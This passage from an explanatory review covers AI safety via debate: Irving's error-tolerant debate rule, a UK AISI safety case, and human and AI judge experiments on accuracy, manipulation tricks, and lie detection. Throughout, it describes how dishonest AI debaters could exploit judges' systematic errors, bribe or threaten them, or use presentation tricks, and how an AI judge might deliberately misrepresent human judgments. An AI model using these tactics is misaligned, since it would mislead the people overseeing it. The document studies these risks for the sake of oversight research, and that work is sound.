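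Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, suggested a partial remedy in May 2025. He described it in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. He assumes that the judge is wrong about no more than a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. (If people do know about a weakness, they may be able to deal with it in other ways.)

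In his version, Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also choose a set of questions, up to a fraction ε of the total. Whenever the debate calls for the judge's answer to one of them, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes.

With ε at 1%, Bob could rewrite ten of the 1,024 numbers. This defeats Alice's trick with the misread 52, because Bob can change the judge's 152 back to 52. But if Bob is the dishonest one and Alice gives the true total, he can make her look wrong by rewriting a single number, so she can no longer win with any claim that depends on every number in the list.

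Alice can still win with a claim that leaves some room for error. Suppose 700 of the 1,024 numbers are below 100, and she claims that more than half of them are. Bob can change at most ten answers, which leaves her with 690. Irving's general result is that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if her claim has an argument that survives errors in an ε-fraction of the answers. Some true claims therefore lose, as in prover-estimator debate, though here Alice has to survive large changes to a few answers instead of small changes to many probabilities.

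The rule is incomplete unless it specifies which questions the fraction refers to. People might correctly answer 99% of the questions they normally get, but trained debaters could bring them strange, rare questions, most of which belong to the other 1%. So evidence that people are usually right about ordinary questions does not show that debate is safe. A developer can find out which questions the debates end on by watching the trained debaters, but must still assume how often the judge gets those questions wrong.

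In practice, Bob's set contains far too many questions to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. When a question comes up, Cliff decides whether Bob may overrule the judge on it. The developer resets Cliff to the saved state each time so that his choices cannot shift to suit the debate. To enforce the limit, the developer draws sample questions and counts how many Cliff would let Bob overrule, which should be around ten in 1,000 if ε is 1%. Alice and Bob both start from the saved copy, so both can roughly predict what Cliff will do.

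Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard. Irving considers building up Cliff's choices gradually as the debate narrows, but does not know how, because different branches of the debate may need answers to some of the same questions. If the debaters have limited computing power, they can guard only against sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. Irving thinks something useful could still be proved in that case, but is not confident.

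Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, asked how anyone would choose ε. Irving had said that the assumptions about people should be testable by experiment. Dai objected that many of the questions people would have to judge have no known right answers to check their judgments against.

Irving gave two answers. The first is to use more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and more time, to get more accurate judgments, which is sometimes possible, and to use these as a standard for the ordinary judge. The second is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended work, and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second method "isn't amazing", though he expected developers to set many safety parameters this way.

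Neither method gives much assurance about errors that nobody suspects. A larger team may miss the same errors as the ordinary judge. Raising ε until the work suffers shows how large a tolerance is practical, but the judge's real error rate may be higher. If it is, the guarantee does not apply, and the debates might not reveal this.

Dai also asked which claims Alice could still win with, given Bob's power. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, but ε is a fraction of all programs. The programs relevant to the debate are a tiny part of that total, so Bob can rewrite every useful answer and stay well within his limit. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai was not sure how relevant the analogy was. It assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing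 the question, which fits the version with Cliff, where the developer saves the copy after the question is known. The objection seems strongest for specialised questions, which make up very little of any broad collection. Measuring ε on a narrower set of questions would limit Bob more, but someone would then have to show that the judge is reliable on that set.

Another approach is to make the judge's errors harder to exploit. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might help. If jurors have different blind spots, a debater has to find a question that misleads most of them at once. Even a large jury gives no such protection if its members all share one blind spot.

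### Where a safety case depends on the judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched one for debate in 2025 to find out what researchers would still have to show. The system they consider is an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question and let it work for perhaps 12 hours, in which it might do one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The questions exclude value judgments, and the system is not supposed to be extremely superhuman.

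The argument has four main claims, and the judge matters much more to some of them than to others.

| Claim | Main support | Dependence on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play | Evidence that training has levelled off and that the debaters are not avoiding strategies that would win | Low, since debaters can learn to play well before a judge who is wrong |
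| When they play this well, the system is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time | A proof about the debate rules, plus evidence that people judge well | Direct |
| The error rate stays that low during use | Continued training with the same reward | Indirect, because the judge's decisions determine the reward |
| Errors at this rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Limits on what the system can do | Indirect, because the calculation needs a correct value for ε |

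To defend the claim about ε, Buhl and colleagues imagine a debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge deciding every branch. It would be too large to run. A real debate follows a single path, and a proof would have to show that it gives nearly the same answer as the full debate. That proof would help only if the full debate's answers are true. If the judge makes the same mistake in many branches, they may be false, and a real debate that matches the full one would give the same false answers.

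During training, the judge would usually be an AI model that imitates people, so its verdicts can be wrong because people are systematically wrong about the world or because the model is systematically wrong about what people would decide. The model might also misrepresent their judgment on purpose to help the system being trained. Buhl and colleagues hope to rule this out by showing that the model is not capable of this deception. That may be possible to show because the judge does not have to be superhuman.

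For the human part, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare people's judgments with known answers. The results might not carry over to other fields. Researchers could look for known biases there but might overlook unknown ones, and nobody yet knows how low the systematic error needs to be. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

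Even careful judges would make some errors because of how the debate divides up the work. A dishonest debater could use "effective" to mean "better than nothing" in one part of an argument and "better than the current treatment" in another. If each judge sees only one part, every part may look fine even though the whole argument is invalid. Cross-examination can penalize a debater for this switch, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol the safety case relies on, has no such rule. Buhl and colleagues hope that future protocols will combine the two.

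The developers would also have a version of the model check each finished paper in several separate debates, and use the paper only if it passed all of them. These repeated checks help most when their errors are independent. If each check had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, five checks would all miss it once in 100,000 times. But five checks are not much better than one when the flaw is of a kind the judge consistently misses.

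For the claim about harm, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a perfectly competent schemer had chosen it to do as much damage as possible, since nobody can tell where the judge will fail. They argue that ruining a piece of research without being caught would take more bad actions than the error rate allows in one run. If 1% of the actions in a 200-action run were bad, that would be two bad actions, which might be too few. The limit has to hold within each run, because an average of 1% over 100 equally long runs would also allow every action in one run to be bad and none in the other 99.

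Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They mention the hopeful possibility that people may make fewer mistakes where mistakes would be more serious, so the remaining errors would do little harm. That may be true of people's ordinary mistakes, but a dishonest debater would look for the exceptions. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, as in Irving's proposal.

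### Judging debaters far more capable than people

In August 2026, Irving discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference called ILIAD III with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving was by then chief scientist at a new organisation, Resolution. The two began by stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, meaning the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving raised his hand to show strong disagreement.

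Irving's written work argues for optimism without requiring people to understand everything a superhuman system does. They have to be right about most of the small questions that debates end on, and an equally capable opponent can help them avoid the questions they would get wrong. The safety case is also for a system that is not extremely superhuman, doing research that could make later, more capable systems safer. If that works, nobody has to judge the most capable systems with today's methods.

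The theory also gives grounds for pessimism. A more capable debater will probably be better at finding the judge's mistakes, including ones that no experiment has turned up. People can measure their own error rate only on questions whose answers they can check. An equally capable opponent may be able to point out a misleading argument, but this helps only if the judge is still willing to listen. Kovařík and Carey warned that a debater might bribe or threaten the judge, or find the human equivalent of a software bug. A threat could work even if the debater could not carry it out, as long as the judge believed it. Irving's rule lets Bob replace the judge's answers to a limited set of questions, but it does not protect a judge whom Alice has persuaded to ignore the rules.

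## Experiments on whether human judges reach the right answer

Since 2022, several teams have had people judge well over a thousand debates. The judges' verdicts were right between 58% and 88% of the time, depending on the study. Much of the difference seems to come from what the judges could check and what they already believed.

### Early debates that did not help

The first tests found that debaters' arguments did not help judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for answers to QuALITY questions. About half of the answers were wrong. Each argument ran to at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked the answer they had defended. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds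 with the full story, usually about 5,000 words. They had only the story for some questions, the story and both sides' extracts for others, and the story, extracts and arguments for the rest. They did best with the extracts but no arguments, and worst with only the story.

About a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues also suspected the format was at fault, because the two writers worked separately and neither pointed out flaws in the other's case. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of rebuttals by professional writers and gave a smaller, selected group of judges up to five minutes per decision.

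When these judges had only the story and extracts, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they also had arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges scored better by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without the arguments.

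### Debates about a hidden story

The New York experiment drew its questions from the same collection but hid the story from judges, and got a different result. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time. The best possible score was probably around 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had mistakes in the answer key. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and debaters revealed only about 3.5% of the story.

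Khan and colleagues made the same comparison using AI debaters (OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo) and 21 human judges who had passed a training and selection phase. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words in total. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why debate worked in their experiment but not in the earlier ones. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater who lied always had to expect another reply. Their judges could question the debaters, and they could not see the story. Judges in the earlier experiments could skim it, which may have helped them more than reading the arguments. Khan and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first two reasons. Their debates always ended after three rounds, and judges who could ask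 questions during the debate did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. The hidden story is therefore the most likely explanation.

Hiding the story from judges leaves more room for debate to help. Parrish and colleagues' judges were right about 75% of the time without any arguments, while judges who know nothing about a story start at 50% or 60% and can learn a lot from a few good quotations. But the amount quoted can't fully explain why debate helps, because consultants in the New York experiment quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, and the consultants' judges were still less accurate. The opponent in a debate seems to have helped by quoting what the other side would have left out. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

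Both experiments used software that confirmed which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues expect that without it, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer was right.

Another weakness of the New York comparison is that the researchers developed the consultancy condition only in June 2023, about four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed over that time. This is less worrying because Khan and colleagues found the same ten-point gap in a more tightly controlled study.

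Khan and colleagues also found that judges' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. Discarding every verdict on which the judge was less than 75% sure would leave about 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have firm opinions. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim of this kind is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes in masks might wrongly reject it, so holding mainstream views doesn't guarantee a right answer. The two groups were about equally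 accurate at the start.

Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated whether each claim was true, citing reference material, and the judge could question them over three rounds. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies.

Overall, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report an advantage of 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the second figure is not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so the smaller advantage for sceptics does not mean that debate did little for them.

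| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The groups reacted differently to a single consultant. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. People who generally trust scientific authority may also be more willing to trust an AI that cites sources, though the study did not test this. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because a statistical model that allowed for each person judging several claims did not find a clear difference between them in how much better debate worked than consultancy.

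An opposing debater helped protect judges from being persuaded to give up a right answer. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Judges were overconfident after both kinds of session, but less so after debates.

### Mistaken beliefs about science and technology

Carro and colleagues published the most recent of these studies in October 2026. They analysed judgments from 507 people, each of whom judged only one debate or consultancy so that nobody could learn from earlier ones. They used ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and pictures of black holes.

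Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. About half of the participants chose correctly. Where clearly more participants chose one statement than the other, the researchers removed some of the larger group's responses at random. Participants then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

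One debate was about what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater said the government had banned them, and pointed to Concorde as proof that they existed. The other debater said the government had paid for research and then given up on the idea, and argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

Of the 92 people who judged a debate in this way, 41.3% chose the right specific statement before the debate and 57.6% after it, a gain that Carro and colleagues report as statistically significant. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 corrected themselves, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong answer.

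Among 80 participants in consultancies, 16 of the 39 who were initially wrong became right and 18 of the 41 who were initially right became wrong, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debates.

Only 53 of the 92 people who read a debate ended up with the right answer, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin. The advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. The consultancy group started ten percentage points more accurate, and with so few people, the final gap between 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy could be chance.

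The results were worse for people with a mistaken general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, but the dishonest debater still won 25 of their 45 debates. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, training would favour the dishonest debater whenever the judges shared such a misconception. This is the kind of systematic error identified as a risk in the theory, and here it came from the judges' ignorance rather than a trick by the debater.

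People did worse here than in the story experiments, probably in part because they couldn't check the debaters' claims. The debaters had no source text to quote from, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. Judges could only decide which account sounded more plausible, which may be hard for someone who has never heard of exascale computing.

The questions may also have caused some of the errors. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements, and no subject experts verified them. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater claimed that a 1973 ban had held back a functioning market, but also said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. An attentive judge could reasonably have counted this against the honest side.

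### Related questions and confident verdicts

If a debate corrects someone's understanding of a topic, it should also help them answer other questions on that topic. Carro and colleagues tested this by giving 89 people a debate on one question and then asking them another on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

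The debates suited this test well because the researchers required each debater to argue from a general position. One side always assumed that supersonic airliners had existed and the other that they had not, so anyone who accepted the honest side's case also had a reason to answer the second question correctly.

People were right 50.6% of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. The second figure is almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had read about, so Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over. That may be true, but 58.4% is not significantly better than chance either, and the second question might have been easier than the first. Because the groups were small, the true difference between the two kinds of test could plausibly be up to 13 to 15 points in either direction.

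More confident judges were right somewhat more often. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss their debates, 61.3% of verdicts were right. This rose to 74.0% among people who were at least 75% confident, and to 75.0% among the just over a quarter who were at least 85% confident. A developer who kept only the most confident verdicts would therefore still get one in four wrong. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, so a confidence threshold that works with checked quotations may not be safe without them.

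Carro and colleagues also found that people who were unsure beforehand gained about four or five points more from debate than people who were confident, but this difference could be due to chance.

### Voting and discussion

All the experiments so far used one judge at a time. Carro and colleagues tried both voting and discussion to test the suggestion that diverse juries are harder to fool.

To test voting, the researchers afterwards sorted participants into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

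Most of this gain came from the debates themselves. In the experiments that supplied these groups, about 59% of individual judges were right after reading a debate, so taking a majority added only a few points. Voting can lower accuracy when most members share a mistaken belief. Groups in which most members had started with a mistaken general belief were right only 41.7% of the time after the debate.

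Discussing the debate afterwards did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In one version, small groups talked about their debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it and was 62.2% after the discussion, although their confidence increased during the discussion. In another version, each person talked with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, without being told that these were AI models. Accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but these changes were not statistically significant.

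Panels of AI judges showed more clearly how discussion can go wrong. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each told to hold either the true or the false general belief, read a debate and then discussed it. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. A judge who was the only one with the right answer gave in somewhat more often than a judge who was the only one with the wrong answer, although this could be chance.

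Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges that came from several different models and had different personas, but slightly lowered it in panels of seven copies of one model. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy in any type of panel. Both results support the idea that diversity matters more than the number of judges. But Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas at the same time, so it is unclear which helped. They also did not test voting by mixed panels, which would be the most direct test of the theory.

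### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues conclude that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. Most of the AI judges did show no significant improvement from debate, but they started from a very different position than the people. When allowed to use their own knowledge, the larger commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything, so they had little to correct.

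| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Every commercial model still ended up far more accurate on these questions than the human judges.

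The three small models at the bottom of the table tended to side with whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the honest debater's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Kovařík and Carey's warning sign, a result that changes when the order is reversed, would have revealed this bias without an answer key.

To make the models more like people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also told them what to believe about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then tended to stick to the belief it was given. When it was told to hold the true general belief, its accuracy rose slightly after a debate, from 91.4% to 93.4%. When it was told to hold the false one, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

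These results may say more about how models follow instructions than about debate. The researchers told the models to answer from an assigned point of view and set aside their general knowledge, but also to change position if the arguments were strong enough. The models were therefore playing a role, unlike a person who actually holds a false belief. Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the beliefs and backgrounds of their human participants, and got the opposite result. GPT-4o judges with these personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Carro and colleagues think the difference may depend on how strongly an assigned belief overrides the model's general knowledge.

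### What the comparison with consultancy measures

Human judges were about ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all four studies that compared the two, though accuracy varied widely between studies.

| Study | Debaters | Questions | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Hidden story | 78% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Hidden story | 74% | 84% |
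| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | COVID-19 claims | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Science and technology | 49% | 58% |

The agreement is partly a coincidence, since the studies used different questions and people, and the gap in the last row might be due to chance. But the agreement suggests that an opposing debater usually helps judges reach the right answer, including when they are poorly equipped to decide.

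Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy does not mean that people would gain ten points by replacing an ordinary AI assistant with a debate, because the consultant is wrong half of the time and real assistants are usually right more often. Michael and colleagues describe such a consultant as a worst case for ordinary training by human feedback. On Carro and colleagues' questions, someone who asked GPT-5.2 and believed the answer would have been right about 85% of the time, far more often than the people who read a debate. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody can tell whether the assistant deserves that trust, and consultancy is a reasonable stand-in only for those cases.

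Like the New York experiment, the three later studies always assigned one debater to defend the right answer, so none of them could test what happens when both debaters make the same mistake. A debater might also argue less well for an answer it does not believe.

### How well the dishonest side argued

These accuracies also depend on how skilled the dishonest debaters were. The AI debaters had no training in deception. Their developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, and the researchers only instructed them to defend a wrong answer.

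In 2023, at least, AI models were bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Michael and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4 as well as with people. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough to give itself away, whereas an honest consultant could never fully remove the judge's doubts. Human consultants lied much better and fooled the judge 40% of the time.

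When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. When skilled people argued instead, judges were right more often in debates and less often in consultancies than with GPT-4, as supporters of debate hope. However, these differences between the AI and human results are small enough to be due to chance.

Khan and colleagues tested the same idea by making AI models more persuasive. They had a model write up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, because the selection improved arguments for right answers more than arguments for wrong ones. With more persuasive consultants, the arguments for wrong answers improved more, and the judges became less accurate.

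This is some of the best evidence that the truth has an advantage in debate, but choosing the best of 16 attempts is much weaker than training a model to win, because it can only pick out arguments that an honestly trained model was already likely to produce. The team had also tried question sets without a hidden text, but the models often gave up on the wrong answers they had to defend, so judges could reach the right answer without detecting a lie.

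Even the human debaters may have missed the best dishonest strategies. Michael and colleagues point out that these are hard to identify from transcripts, because someone would have to invent a strategy and then guess whether it would fool the judge and whether the honest debater could answer it. They ranked their debaters on how well they defended wrong answers, but the debaters had only a few months to learn what worked on their judges.

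## Experiments with manipulated or one-sided arguments

A debater trained to win might learn to use presentation tricks that add no evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote such tricks into one side of a debate and measured how much the verdicts changed.

### Tricks in one side's case

The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. In one, a rich woman leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party and it disappears. The thief is a guest, Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the thick carpet. Colonel Barrow is innocent, but he also visits the restroom, from which the necklace is visible. For each story, the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had found most suspicious, so the false side always had some grounds for its accusation.

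One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect. Each set out some facts, argued its case, and then replied to the other side. The debaters could not invent evidence, and the judges never saw the story.

Liu and colleagues then had a model rewrite one side's argument and reply in one of four ways. With anchoring, the debater treats one early point as the standard and asks whether anything the opponent mentions outweighs it. With fallacies, the debater uses faulty reasoning, such as pretending there are only two possibilities. With jargon, the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language. With length, the debater adds a second reason for the same conclusion. The researchers made two versions of each manipulation for each side of each story, for a total of 64 manipulated debates, and added one unmanipulated debate per story.

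Each of 369 people judged one of these 68 debates and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often judges chose the side that spoke first when that side used a trick (66.9%) and when its opponent did (49.7%).

All four tricks seemed to work about equally well, but only about 75 people judged each one, and none had a statistically significant effect alone.

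| Trick | Shift towards the manipulated side | Judges who noticed any bias | Judges who named the right side | Judges who named the right trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | 56.8% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | 53.9% | 23.7% | 7.9% |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | 49.3% | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| Length | 11.1 points | 61.1% | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| All four | 8.6 points | 55.2% | 29.6% | 11.1% |
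| No trick | – | 48.6% | – | – |

Judges were right about half of the time, with or without a trick, compared with 58% in Carro and colleagues' debates about science and technology. The tricks hardly changed overall accuracy because they helped the true side as often as the false one. If only the dishonest side had used them, a shift of this size would have left judges right in roughly 43% of debates. Training on such verdicts would also reward honest debaters for using tricks.

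The 8.6 points probably overstate what an average attempt at manipulation would achieve. Liu and colleagues first showed every manipulated debate to six AI judges. They kept it if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. One debate that passed used jargon on the false side and led all five AI judges who had been right to switch to that side. But a debater in training would also try many arguments and keep the ones that worked, with far more attempts and feedback from the actual judge, so the figure could understate what training might produce.

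The length condition also tests more than presentation, because the longer side gave the judge more evidence. In the necklace story, the extra evidence against the colonel was that his baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide the necklace. One judge wrongly chose the longer side and cited the pockets as a reason, but it isn't unreasonable to be swayed by additional evidence.

A more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the trick, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the unmanipulated debate. An opponent who could respond might have pointed out that there were more than two possibilities, or translated the jargon into plain English. The experiment shows that judges don't correct for such tricks by themselves, but it didn't test whether a competent opponent could get them to.

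### How many judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias, which the researchers defined as features of an argument's style or reasoning that might influence a judge. In the manipulated debates, 55.2% of judges said they had noticed bias, compared with 48.6% in the debates that weren't manipulated, so a judge's report of bias was almost no evidence that bias was present.

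Only 88 of the 297 people who judged a manipulated debate, or 30%, named the manipulated side, and 11% named the type of trick. Many of the 88 correct answers may have been lucky guesses. If the 164 people who noticed a bias had each picked a side at random, about 82 would have been right, though not all of them picked a side, because they could also answer "both", "neither" or "not sure". Length was the easiest trick to identify, presumably because anyone can see that one speech is longer than another.

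People who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising the bias may lead people to discount the argument. This is plausible, but people were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so deciding against a debater may instead have made them more inclined to call that debater biased.

Spotting the manipulated side did not make judges more accurate either. Those who identified it were right 52.3% of the time, and the rest 51.2%. One would expect this if those judges simply distrusted the manipulated side, because that side was telling the truth in half of the debates. To benefit from spotting the manipulation, a judge would have to disregard it and assess the evidence itself.

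Judges who said they were familiar with the type of trick in their debate chose the manipulated side as often as those who were not. Those who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, against 58% for those who knew them least, though this difference is only just statistically significant. Unlike in Khan and colleagues' debates, confidence did not indicate accuracy, since the most confident judges were right less than half of the time.

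An Italian experiment, *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), tested detection more directly by making it the whole task. In a game at a science festival, players questioned two copies of GPT-4.1 about an incident such as a hacked email account. One copy had to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each copy four questions and then had to shut down the liar. They chose correctly in 56.6% of 415 games, slightly more often than chance would predict.

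The usual interrogation methods did not help. Asking both AI models similar questions, as most players did, made no clear difference. Players who accused a model outright were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not, perhaps because an accusation gives the liar a chance to deny it convincingly.

Yet the liar answered more evasively than the honest model. It replied with a question three times as often, and 29.8% of its answers contained a hedge such as "perhaps", compared with 16.6% of the honest model's. A simple statistical model identified the liar 75.6% of the time, using four features of this kind and no information about what the answers meant. Players seem to have concentrated on the content of the answers and missed the evasive style.

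A developer could give judges a tool like this, but it might not keep working. The statistical model was based on the habits of one AI model in three fictional scenarios, and nobody had trained that AI model to avoid detection. If hedging made debaters lose, training would probably remove it. The two AI models in the game also had no access to each other's statements and could not contradict them, so players had to find any inconsistencies between them without help.

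### Speaking order and physical evidence

Speaking order had the largest effect in Liu and colleagues' data, larger than any of the four tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Without any manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. The manipulated side also did better when it spoke first, winning 67% of the time compared with 50% when it spoke second.

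This result could reflect a strong advantage for the first speaker or a difference between the stories. The researchers balanced speaking order across the four stories but kept it fixed within each one. The true side always went first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and always second in those about a briefcase and a school trophy. If the first two mysteries were easier, the results would look the same.

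The AI judges' verdicts are weak evidence that speaking order did affect people. The six models sided with the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts on the four unmanipulated debates, so the first speaker's case was not obviously stronger. However, AI judges may be biased by speaking order themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that debating in turns favoured whoever spoke second. Running every debate in both orders would show whether order affects people. If it does affect them this much, developers could at least choose the order at random, so that it favours neither side on average.

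Liu and colleagues also looked at the reasons 242 of the judges gave for their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on anything else, such as a suspect's opportunity or suspicious behaviour. The researchers suggest that directing judges' attention to certain kinds of evidence might help them.

The breakdown by story makes this less promising. Only 3 of the 56 people who cited physical evidence had judged the two stories that people found hardest. In the quarterback story, those who cited it did slightly worse than other judges, with 63% correct against 76%. Nearly all of the advantage came from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. But the main physical evidence in that story was the heel marks, which point to the culprit, Fiona.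 Judges who found the heel marks convincing chose her, and many of those who chose the colonel had been thinking about his pockets. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence would help only when that evidence points to the truth.

Judges who paid attention to physical evidence were also vulnerable to the tricks, choosing the manipulated side 69% of the time. Those who based their verdict on inconsistencies in the story chose it in only 2 of 8 cases. Eight cases are too few to support a conclusion, but telling judges to check for contradictions would be worth testing.

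### Persuasion without an opponent

Many more people have taken part in experiments in which a single AI tries to change their minds. These experiments show how convincing a falsehood can be when nobody challenges it, though they can't show how well debate works.

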